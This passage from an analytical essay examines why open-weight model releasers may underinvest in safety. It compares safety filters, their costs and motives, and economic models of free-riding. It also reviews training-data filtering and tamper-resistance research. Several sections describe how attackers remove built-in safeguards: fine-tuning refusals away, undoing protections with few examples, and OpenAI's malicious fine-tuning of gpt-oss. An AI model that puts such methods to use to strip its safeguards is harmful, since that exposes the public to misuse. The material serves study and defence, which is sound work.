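ShieldGemma comes last in one column and first in the other, probably in part because people who build tests disagree about what is unsafe. Qwen3Guard labels some messages "controversial", which its strict setting counts as unsafe and its loose setting lets through. On one test set in *OpenGuardrails*, the same Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 with the strict setting and 76.0 with the loose one. On another, it scored 68.8 with the strict setting and 81.3 with the loose one.

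Llama Guard 4 also did worse than its predecessor in both comparisons, although Meta had found it as good or better. Meta doesn't publish comparisons with competitors because, it says, their filters follow different policies. That is a reasonable objection to rankings like these, but a bank also has its own idea of what is unsafe, so it can't rely on Meta's figures either. It would have to test the filter on its own messages.

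The main difficulty for filters that work from a written policy is the policy's complexity. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger version managed this 46.3 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). That was slightly better than GPT-5 (43.2 percent) but worse than Safety Reasoner (52.2 percent), which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI also concedes that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

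In a harder test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a long policy and asked them to list every rule the conversation broke. When the policy had about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the whole list right in 38.6 percent of cases. With exceptions and conditions added, which brought the average policy to about 29 rules, it did so in only 2 percent, compared with 35.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Its score on these policies rose to 42.3 percent when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already sorted for it.

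These scores probably understate how well the filter blocks conversations. The conversations broke about six rules on average, so a filter could miss several violations and still flag the conversation. But a business whose policy has many exceptions can't rely on the filter to apply them correctly.

### What they cost to run

Each safety check requires running another model. Llama Guard 4 fits on a single chip, and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) lists a memory requirement of 8 gigabytes for its filter, which many gaming computers have. AI Viewer's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists a price of $0.075 per million input tokens (pieces of words). If the policy and conversation together come to 2,000 tokens, a million checks would cost $150, plus the cost of the reasoning the model writes. Checking a conversation against 29 rules separately would take 29 runs.

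Checking everything carefully can still be expensive for a company. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of all computing in some recent launches. To save money, it uses small, fast classifiers to find content that might be a problem and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. It sometimes runs this slower check in the background so that users don't have to wait.

### What the releaser gains

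The best-documented commercial use of safety tools is to reassure corporate buyers. IBM promises "enterprise-grade trust" in *Granite trust, safety and security* and presents Granite Guardian as part of it. IBM also offers companies that use Granite on watsonx, its AI platform, protection against intellectual-property claims, according to ITPro's *IBM just launched powerful new open source AI models*. Meta wrote in 2025 that it hoped its new tools and other updates would make it "even easier for developers to build with Llama".

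The latest changes to Granite Guardian also suit corporate buyers. Ollama (2026) reports that from version 3.3 to version 4.1, the model's score for detecting harmful content fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79, while its score for checking whether an answer followed several instructions at once rose from 0.458 to 0.844. Better instruction checking helps a company make sure that its chatbot follows instructions, including those unrelated to safety.

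Download counts suggest that demand for filters is much smaller than demand for models. Hugging Face showed 7,444 downloads of Nvidia's filter in a month, while gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million. The comparison is rough, because a bank can download a filter once and use it on millions of messages, and many companies rent filtering as a service. Still, most people who download an open model probably don't also install a filter from one of these families.

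Filters also increase demand for computing. In the bank example, every answer takes two runs of Llama Guard and one of the chatbot. Nvidia optimizes its filter for its own chips, and it gains from these extra runs whichever company made the chatbot's model. Nvidia offers a packaged version of NeMo Guardrails free for research, development and testing, which suggests it hopes to charge for production use. Google's cloud business has a filtering service called Model Armor, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a new feature in September 2026, a year and a half after ShieldGemma 2 came out. Google may put more work into the filter that brings in cloud customers.

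A company can also try to influence which hazards others test for. Llama Guard's categories follow a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, with one addition by Meta. In *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta said it hoped to "drive adoption of industry standards like this". Nvidia has since aligned its main categories with the same list, and Zhang and colleagues adapted their ten subjects from an MLCommons test. A common list saves Meta from having to meet a different one for every customer. It doesn't give Meta much control, though, because MLCommons maintains the list and competitors can use it too.

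There is less evidence that companies publish filters to impress regulators. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers from content such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, developed with advice from Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which announced the policies, also mentions OpenAI's call for protections across the industry. A company with this record can tell lawmakers that it acts without being forced to. But the policies are also useful to developers, which gave OpenAI a reason to publish them regardless of how lawmakers would respond.

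Finally, a free filter makes it easier for the company releasing a model to leave responsibility with the adopter. Meta optimized Llama Guard 4 for English and expects developers who use other languages to make sure their products are safe. Nvidia calls trustworthy AI a "shared responsibility" and asks developers to check that its filter suits their industry. OpenAI argues that developers are "best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products. This is often true, since a bank knows its customers and legal duties better than OpenAI does, but the argument is much less convincing when the adopter is the source of the risk.

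### ROOST

Free filters have the free-rider problem that Lerner and Tirole described. Some of the companies that benefit from them now share the cost through ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed in February 2025. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts ROOST's funding at $27 million. ROOST aims to provide software for moderators, policy templates and test data, so that small websites don't have to build their own.

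ROOST helped OpenAI find out what developers needed from gpt-oss-safeguard, test the model and write its instructions. It also runs a group where users share policies and results, and where OpenAI published its policies for teenagers. The chat service Discord was among the early testers. Discord and the games platform Roblox have to moderate huge numbers of messages whether or not they release AI models, so they benefit directly from better tools. But ROOST's $27 million is less than 0.5% of what Nvidia spent on its deal with Poolside, and ROOST mostly works on tools that a website chooses to run.

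### Whom a filter protects

If a customer asks a bank's chatbot to write a convincing email from a fake tax office, a more accurate filter is more likely to stop the chatbot from complying. But it doesn't hinder a fraudster who runs the same model without the filter. Casper and colleagues therefore leave filters out of their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) introduced ShieldGemma 2, a tool for checking both synthetic and natural images. A website could use a tool like this to reject some harmful uploads, but people making abuse images have no reason to run it on their own computers.

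Supporters of these tools can reply that most adopters are businesses willing to use them, and that filters prevent harm in those businesses' products. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to stop eating can do serious damage even if nobody intended it. A business's filters can also protect outsiders, as the fake tax email shows. A cloud company could filter requests from everyone who rents its machines, including customers who don't want filtering.

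This is a good reason to publish and improve filters, but it doesn't show that they prevent most of the harm, because a few adopters could cause a large share of it. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose 9,990 businesses each use a filter that prevents $1,000 of harm, while ten criminals run the model without one and cause $2 million of harm each. The filters would prevent about $10 million of harm, but the criminals would cause $20 million, which even a perfect filter wouldn't reduce because the criminals wouldn't use it.

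## The argument that releasers pay too little for safety

Only a safeguard in the weights themselves could hinder the fraudster who leaves out the filter, and the releaser would have to pay for it before publishing the model. The argument that commercial releasers spend too little on such safeguards has five premises:

1. The releaser earns its money from something it sells beside the model.
2. Those sales depend on adoption, and adopters choose a model for what they can see and value.
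3. Adopters cannot see some safeguards and dislike others.
4. The harm that these safeguards prevent falls mostly on outsiders.
5. Little of that harm returns to the releaser as a cost.

If all five are true, the releaser will underinvest in safeguards that adopters don't notice or don't want, but not in filters, which help to sell the model. The argument could therefore explain why a company publishes an excellent filter but never tests its model against tampering. If a company did neither, there would have to be some other explanation, such as a lack of money.

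### Objections to the premises

Some releasers, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, also sell access to their models, so they have to deal with fraudsters among their own customers. This gives them a reason to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and the version people download keeps that training. But protecting their own service gives them no reason to make the refusals hard to remove, because customers who only send requests cannot change the weights.

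*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, notes that there is little empirical research on why users choose open models. A business might prefer a company with a record of careful testing even if it couldn't check the tests. If many businesses did, safety work they couldn't check would still bring in customers.

Some adopters would also benefit from safeguards that are hard to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A bank that trains a model on its own letters to customers could end up with a chatbot more willing to explain money laundering, so it would benefit from refusals that survive fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data need not hurt adopters either. Tse and colleagues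 cite recent studies in which this made models much harder to misuse without hurting their performance on unrelated tasks. A vaccine laboratory might still notice gaps in the model's knowledge of biology, while the bank would have no reason to choose the filtered model over another because it would notice no difference.

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest evidence that the harm from open models falls on people other than their releasers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) identifies openly available models as a key driver of non-consensual AI-made sexual images and reports that women and girls are disproportionately harmed. Open models can also harm other AI companies, because weaknesses found in them can expose weaknesses in closed models, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains.

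Some companies that release models are themselves harmed when those models are misused. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, where scammers look for targets, and Alibaba runs online marketplaces that fraudsters can exploit. These companies have a selfish reason to make their models harder to misuse, but that reason is only as strong as their share of the damage. It is weaker still if scammers can switch to another company's model.

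Reputation is probably the best objection to this argument. A company that plans to publish another model next year needs a good name, and a notorious attack carried out with this year's model could frighten off businesses or bring in regulators. Victims might also sue. But none of this can happen unless someone connects the attack with the model. Tse and colleagues explain that a releaser cannot trace a particular misuse of downloaded weights to its source, and that adopters can remove marks meant to identify a model's output. Police and journalists often face the same difficulty, because they can't tell from a fake invoice, for example, which model wrote it.

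Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one releaser expects to bear some of the harm from misuse, or cares about that harm for other reasons. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company cited the risk of misuse, let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai may also have had commercial reasons for delaying the weights, but the early access for security partners is harder to explain by profit alone.

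### When a safeguard pays for itself

A simple rule makes the argument more exact. A company that cares only about profit will adopt a safeguard if

b + λh > c

Here c is the cost of the safeguard, and b is the change it causes in the company's other profits, which may be negative. The expected harm the safeguard prevents is h, in dollars, and λ (lambda) is the share of that harm the company would bear, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Fines, lost reputation and fraud on the company's own websites raise λ. Society should want the safeguard if it passes the same test with λ set to 1, because all of the harm falls on someone, whether inside or outside the company.

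The following figures, in millions of dollars, are invented. The filter attracts cautious businesses and prevents a little harm to outsiders. The built-in safeguard makes the model slightly less attractive but prevents a lot of harm.

| | Filter | Built-in safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (c) | 2 | 5 |
| Change in other profits (b) | +6 | −3 |
| Harm prevented (h) | 1 | 40 |
| Company's net gain if it bears none of the harm | +4 | −8 |
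| Company's net gain if it bears 10 percent | +4.1 | −4 |
| Society's net gain | +5 | +32 |

The company adopts the filter even if it bears none of the harm. It adopts the built-in safeguard only if λ is greater than (c − b)/h, which is 8/40, or 0.2. If it bears less than a fifth of the harm, it will skip the built-in safeguard, which is worth more than six times as much to society as the filter. The table may understate society's gain, because some of the $3 million in lost profit would go to competitors and not be lost to society.

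The harm figure, h, is an average over possible futures. A safeguard that prevents $40 million of fraud every year and one that removes a 1 percent yearly chance of a $4 billion disaster both have an h of 40. A company has less reason to buy protection against the disaster, because it cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $2 billion, it could pay for at most half of a $4 billion disaster and 5 percent of a $40 billion one. λ is therefore small for the worst outcomes, however strict the courts are.

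A company can spend little on safety without underinvesting. Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of tampering methods. If a determined fraudster could remove the built-in safeguard in an afternoon, it might prevent only $4 million of harm. The total benefit would then be −3 + 4 = $1 million, less than the $5 million cost, so the safeguard wouldn't be worthwhile for society either. Critics could still complain that companies do too little research on better safeguards. That research has its own free-rider problem, since competitors can copy any method a company publishes.

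### What openness adds

Companies that keep their models closed also bear only part of the harm, so they too have a reason to spend too little on safety, but they have cheaper ways to prevent harm. Suppose the same company keeps its model on its own servers and monitors it for misuse. Monitoring costs $4 million, drives away customers worth $1 million in profit, and prevents $36 million of the $40 million in harm. The company will monitor if λ, the share of the harm it bears, is greater than 5/36, or about 0.14.

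| Company's share of the harm (λ) | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No monitoring | No built-in safeguard |
| 0.15 | Monitoring | No built-in safeguard |
| 0.25 | Monitoring | Built-in safeguard |

At 10 percent, both companies neglect a measure that would benefit society, but at 15 percent only the releaser neglects it. The closed company's λ is also likely to be higher, because misuse on its servers leaves records that investigators can demand.

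Once the closed company monitors its users, only $4 million of harm is left for a built-in safeguard to prevent, which isn't enough to justify the cost. A safety plan that ignores tampering may therefore make sense for a closed company but not for a releaser that copies it. Tse and colleagues found this problem in an earlier framework that Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, had written with Shanghai AI Lab. For moderate-risk models, the framework relied on controls over customers and the API, which a releaser gives up.

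The releaser must also decide earlier whether to pay for safety. A closed company can wait until it sees signs of fraud before paying for monitoring, but a releaser has to pay for a built-in safeguard before publication, when it can only predict the harm.

Closed models can lose some of these advantages. Tse and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API can sometimes override its safeguards too. In that case the company needs tamper-resistant safeguards for much the same reason a releaser does, although it can still close the customer's account.

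### When two companies release similar models

So far, the built-in safeguard has prevented $40 million of harm whatever other companies do. If two companies publish equally capable models, a criminal can use whichever is easier to misuse. Suppose, then, that the safeguards prevent the harm only if both companies adopt them. Each would pay a total of $8 million (5 in costs and 3 in lost profits), and each bears a quarter of the harm, or $10 million, if it happens. These are one company's losses in millions of dollars:

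| | The other company adopts | The other company does not |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts | 8 | 18 |
| It does not adopt | 10 | 10 |

If the other company adopts the safeguards, adopting them saves a company $2 million. If the other doesn't, adopting them wastes $8 million, because the criminals use the unprotected model and the harm happens anyway. The outcome is stable if both companies adopt or if neither does. Both companies and everyone else would prefer that both adopt. The safeguards would cost $16 million in total and prevent $40 million of harm.

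A company that bore 25 percent of the harm would have adopted the safeguard if it had no competitor. If it has one, it must be more than 80 percent sure that the competitor will adopt the safeguard too, since 80 percent of $10 million is the $8 million it would spend. With three companies on the same terms, each would have to be about 90 percent sure of each of the others.

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, analyse problems of this kind and find that identical companies often face two possible outcomes, one in which they all invest in protection and one in which none do. Their main example is airline baggage checks. A bomb can reach an airline in a bag that another airline accepted without checking, so an airline has much less reason to pay for checks if it expects the others not to. They conclude that insurance and liability may not solve the problem, and that getting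 every company to invest may require regulation, taxes or an industry association.

Marginal risk can also mislead here. If a company expects its competitor to publish an unprotected model, it can truthfully call the marginal risk of doing the same zero, and so can the competitor. OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm a model would add to existing technology, using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as baselines. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it makes how much protection seems worthwhile depend on what competitors have already published without protection. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that competitive and geopolitical pressures discourage any one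 developer from holding back.

The example assumes that both companies suffer whichever model the criminals use, as they might if a scandal hurt the reputation of all open models. Suppose instead that each company bears a quarter of the harm done with its own model, and that criminals split evenly between two unprotected models. Each company then loses $5 million if neither adopts the protection. A company that adopted it alone would drive the criminals to its competitor and save that $5 million, but the protection costs $8 million. If the company bore more than 40 percent of the harm done with its own model, it would adopt the protection whatever its competitor did. Being able to trace misuse to a particular model would therefore help both by raising λ and by rewarding the company that acts first.

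### Varian on weakest links

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a city wall to compare three ways people's work can combine to keep a system safe. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, the person who gains most relative to the cost does all the work and the others free ride. If attackers can climb over the lowest part, safety depends on whoever does least. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one person builds it and the others again do nothing.

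If the models are equally useful to a criminal, the weakest built-in safeguards determine how well everyone is protected. With free filters, protection depends more on the best one, since a bank can combine it with any model and ignore the others. Varian's analysis suggests that companies will be tempted to leave the work on filters to someone else, a problem ROOST partly addresses by sharing the cost. For built-in safeguards, he finds that the person with the lowest benefit relative to cost determines how safe everyone is. Adding more people with different costs reduces safety, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive. By the same reasoning, a new releaser with no reputation to lose could make the safeguards of ten established companies much less valuable.

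Varian also offers a reason for optimism. When people act in turn and can see what the others have done, the group settles on the best of the stable outcomes. In the example with two companies, the first can adopt the safeguard knowing that the second will then adopt it too, because the second would lose $8 million by adopting it and $10 million by not adopting it. AI companies do release their models in turn, so this result may apply to them, but only if the second company bears more than a fifth of the harm and can check that the safeguard works.

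A company also gains nothing by protecting its model if an older, unprotected model is equally capable. Protection is most useful when a company is the first to publish weights with a new dangerous ability, because no unprotected equivalent exists yet.

Varian's builders all live in the city, so nobody else suffers from any work they leave undone in the best stable outcome. If the builders are identical, that outcome is also the best one for society. With releasers, however, most of the harm falls on others. If each company bore only 15 percent of the $40 million, neither would adopt its safeguard even if it were certain that the other would, although society would still gain $24 million from the two safeguards.

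### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose used cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. Every car ought to be sold, but only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. Nobody will pay $1,000 for it. Lowering the price to $800 doesn't help, because the average car on offer is then worth only $400 to its owner and $600 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

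An adopter choosing between two models is in a similar position if one company filtered its training data carefully and the other only says it did. Adopters who would prefer the careful company's model can't identify it, so the company gets nothing for the extra work. Akerlof observes that in such markets the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. A careful releaser might improve the reputation of open models in general and so help its careless competitors.

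Car buyers want a good car and would pay more for one if they could recognise it. But many adopters would not choose a different model even if they had a perfect report on how well it resisted tampering, because that resistance protects someone else. Better information therefore helps much more with safeguards that adopters want but cannot check, such as refusals that survive a bank's own fine-tuning, than with safeguards they don't care about.

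Akerlof describes several remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future, which supports the objection that releasers need a good reputation for their next model. This retaliation works best for faults that customers experience themselves. A bank whose chatbot insults people can avoid the company's next release. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake would not have downloaded that release anyway, so she can hurt the company only if adopters, journalists or officials take up her complaint.

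### Work that nobody measures

Employees may neglect safeguards even when their company wants strong ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies people who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. Its best-known example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers may respond by working harder on the basic skills tested and spending less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

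Suppose an AI engineer can divide a 40-hour week between improving benchmark scores and making safeguards hard to remove. If the company pays a bonus for higher scores and nothing for durable safeguards, the engineer earns the most by spending all 40 hours on the scores. A fixed salary removes that incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that a reward for one task should be weaker when the tasks competing for the same person's time are harder to measure. Companies can also give the measurable tasks to some employees and the rest to others.

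The durability of safeguards is hard to measure, and Tse and colleagues warn that existing tests can overstate it. A company therefore has reason to give safeguard work to a separate team that doesn't compete for the same bonuses. This helps only if the managers want the safeguards. The theory explains how employees can frustrate a careful employer, but not why a profit-seeking company would protect outsiders.

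### The lesson from computer security

Economists and engineers noticed similar problems in computer security long before anyone published a large language model. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argued in 2001 that trouble is likely wherever the people who can protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. In the United States, for example, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a cash machine withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there became careless. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

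The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to measure safety by the size of a company's budget, because a releaser could spend a lot on safety and still protect the wrong people. Anderson credits another example to Varian. Someone might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computer, but not even $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon.

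Anderson also explained why Windows 95 and 98 had so little built-in security. Microsoft needed other companies to write programs for Windows, and compulsory security would have made their work harder. Being early mattered so much that it was rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Releasers also compete for developers, who may resent a model that refuses too much or is difficult to fine-tune. But if a releaser waits until version 3 to fix a dangerous model, people will still have versions 1 and 2. Old copies of Windows mostly endangered people who kept using them or shared a network with them, while an old model can remain useful to criminals even after everyone else has switched to a newer one.

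Outside testing is a common remedy when buyers can't judge quality for themselves, but Anderson was sceptical of tests that the seller pays for. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, a company could look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases are probably worse than average, so they can't show how often the scheme failed, but they do show that a releaser's tampering evaluation is more convincing if someone else chooses and pays the testers.

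### Tsoy's model of safety spending

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) explains more formally why the company that makes a model may spend too little on its safety. In Tsoy's setup, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each business separately. The businesses then decide how much safety training to add for their own purposes and, after that, how much to sell.

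Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the business money. Its cost for each unit it sells is

a + s/Nᵝ, where N = k + (n + 1)ᵖ

The letter s replaces Tsoy's b, and p replaces ρ. The business's own safety training uses k examples and the provider's uses n. N is the combined value of both sets to the business, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The exponent β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents. The exponent p is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own. If p is 0.5, 10,000 general examples are worth only 100 of the agency's. If β is also 0.5, the agency has to quadruple N to halve the cost of accidents that training can prevent.

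Suppose each agency finds it worthwhile to reach an N of 400. If the provider's training is worth 100 examples, the agency adds 300, and if it is worth 250, the agency adds only 150. Extra work by the provider makes the chatbots safer only once its training alone is worth more than 400. Below that, it saves every agency the expense of doing similar work.

The provider may stop too early because it receives only part of this saving. Suppose it could spend $10 million on training that would save ten agencies $2 million each. Together the agencies would pay for it, but they negotiate one at a time, after the provider has spent the money. If the provider can capture only 40 percent of the savings, it gets back $8 million and loses $2 million, so it doesn't do the training.

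In Tsoy's formulas, with subscription fees and p equal to 0.5, a provider that captures half of the gain collects only a quarter as many examples as would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the businesses are still adding their own. The businesses, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take customers from the others. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest, not that the industry as a whole always does.

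Tsoy's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only ordinary errors that more training can reduce. It also leaves out criminals, since every business in it loses money when its chatbot misbehaves. An appendix adds a free open-weight alternative to the paid AI model. This alternative helps businesses negotiate lower fees but doesn't change how much safety training the paid provider does. Businesses that switch to the free model generally end up with less safety training in total. That result depends on Tsoy's assumption that the free model comes with only basic safety training, so it isn't evidence that releasers actually do less.

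Applying the analysis to free weights requires an inference that Tsoy does not make. A releaser that charges no fee cannot negotiate for a share of its adopters' savings, so it can recover them only through the other products it sells. Nvidia could gain if a safer model persuaded travel agencies to run more chatbots, because many of those chatbots would run on its chips. A small developer with no chips or cloud services to sell would gain much less from the same improvement. Neither would earn anything this way from a safeguard that only stopped fraudsters, because the savings would go to the fraudsters' victims, who take no part in the negotiations and may never buy the releaser's other products.

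## What safeguards inside the weights cost and achieve

Whether releasers underinvest in built-in safeguards depends on what the available methods cost and how well they work. Among safeguards that stay in place after a model is downloaded, filtering the training data currently seems the most cost-effective, at least for biology. Training a finished model to resist tampering seems much less cost-effective.

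### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch that differed mainly in their training text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents about the kinds of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

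Their filter starts with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, so this step handles about 92 percent of the collection with very little compute. A small language model then estimates how likely each remaining document is to be dangerous. In the strict version, the researchers skipped this step and removed every document with two or more listed terms. In a milder version, they used the model's estimates for the last 50 billion tokens of training, which restored nearly half of the suspicious documents in that portion.

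| Score (percent) | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, options never shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The biology questions cover subjects close to bioweapons but are harmless in themselves. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the test did not show the options together, the strictly filtered model did no better than guessing. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on the general tests, where gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

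The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly after a small batch of text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost about $100, assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour. But an attacker may lack data to train on. The researchers used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, whose makers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Collecting text that is actually dangerous would probably take more expertise. A government could do it, but a lone extremist would find it much harder.

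Building and running the most thorough filter took only 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model. About 70 percent of that went into building the filter, which a company could use again. The computing needed to run the filter depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also rises with the size of the model, so the filter's share should be even smaller for a larger model. But Casper and colleagues note that a company may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and then have to train the model again.

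Filtering also discards harmless text. The strict filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training data. Removing only those that the small model rated as more likely dangerous than not lowered the figure to 0.94 percent. By that estimate, nearly nine in ten of the documents the strict filter removed were probably harmless.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An attacker could therefore supply the right papers or let the model search for them. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the papers doesn't need the model to find them, though a model could still help by explaining them. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model with no background in biology would also be worse at finding the right papers, as human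 beginners are, but they know of no direct test on large models.

The method seems to work well for precise knowledge that comes from few documents. It is much less effective against tendencies such as rudeness, since a model can be rude without any specific knowledge.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. For gpt-oss, the company filtered out hazardous biology data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* found gpt-oss about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts. Halving the data on a subject still leaves plenty to learn from, which may explain why the filtering had less effect.

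### Training a model to resist tampering

A company can also leave the knowledge in the model and use training to make it hard for attackers to extract. Some methods scramble the model's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. Others simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights until the simulated attack fails.

The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand training on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that the same kinds of protection last several hundred training steps at best when other researchers attack them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes attackers undoing such protections with fewer than 100 examples.

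One reason for the gap is that developers train against a narrow set of attacks and outsiders try different ones. Another is that late training seems to hide knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares the result to a wrapper around abilities the model still has.

Fine-tuning on harmless text can also remove this kind of protection. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by circuit breaking, one of the scrambling methods, on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. The protection quickly failed, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making models worse at using dangerous passages they were given. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

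Methods that last longer tend to damage the model. Casper and colleagues report major losses of general knowledge and fluency. Adopters would notice these losses, and many would switch to a competitor's model. A company that skips today's tamper-resistant training is therefore probably making a sensible choice, even from an outsider's point of view. Better methods would need more research, but Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to do it.

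### Testing a tampered model before release

OpenAI ran a well-documented tampering evaluation on gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, to train the model to comply with harmful requests until it hardly ever refused. This did little damage to its other abilities. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

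The biology results show why ordinary tests are not enough. On questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The tampered version scored above the human expert level of about 20 percent, but it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. No version could complete the attacks on simulated networks without hints.

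OpenAI compared the tampered gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The tampered model scored lower than o3 on almost all of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In biology, the tampered model usually matched or slightly beat the open models. It beat DeepSeek's model by about 3 to 5 points on tests from the non-profit SecureBio.

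OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model had not reached High. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Since the researchers did not give the competing open models the same malicious training, they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated what attackers will eventually do with the model, because tampering methods can improve as long as people keep copies.

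The paper doesn't give the total cost of the work, but its details allow a rough estimate. The researchers assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, and they presumably spent a comparable amount imitating one. The paper has five authors. If each worked for three months at $1 million a year, their pay would come to $1.25 million. Twelve biologists with doctorates also set the human baseline for one of the tests. A reasonable guess for the total is a few million dollars, or around 1 percent of the cost of training a leading model. A simpler test that only removes refusals and repeats the usual questions would cost much less.

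Smaller companies can also run worst-case fine-tuning studies. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes one meant to bring out the most harmful capabilities of the company's Inkling models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, so it already had the tools and staff for the study.

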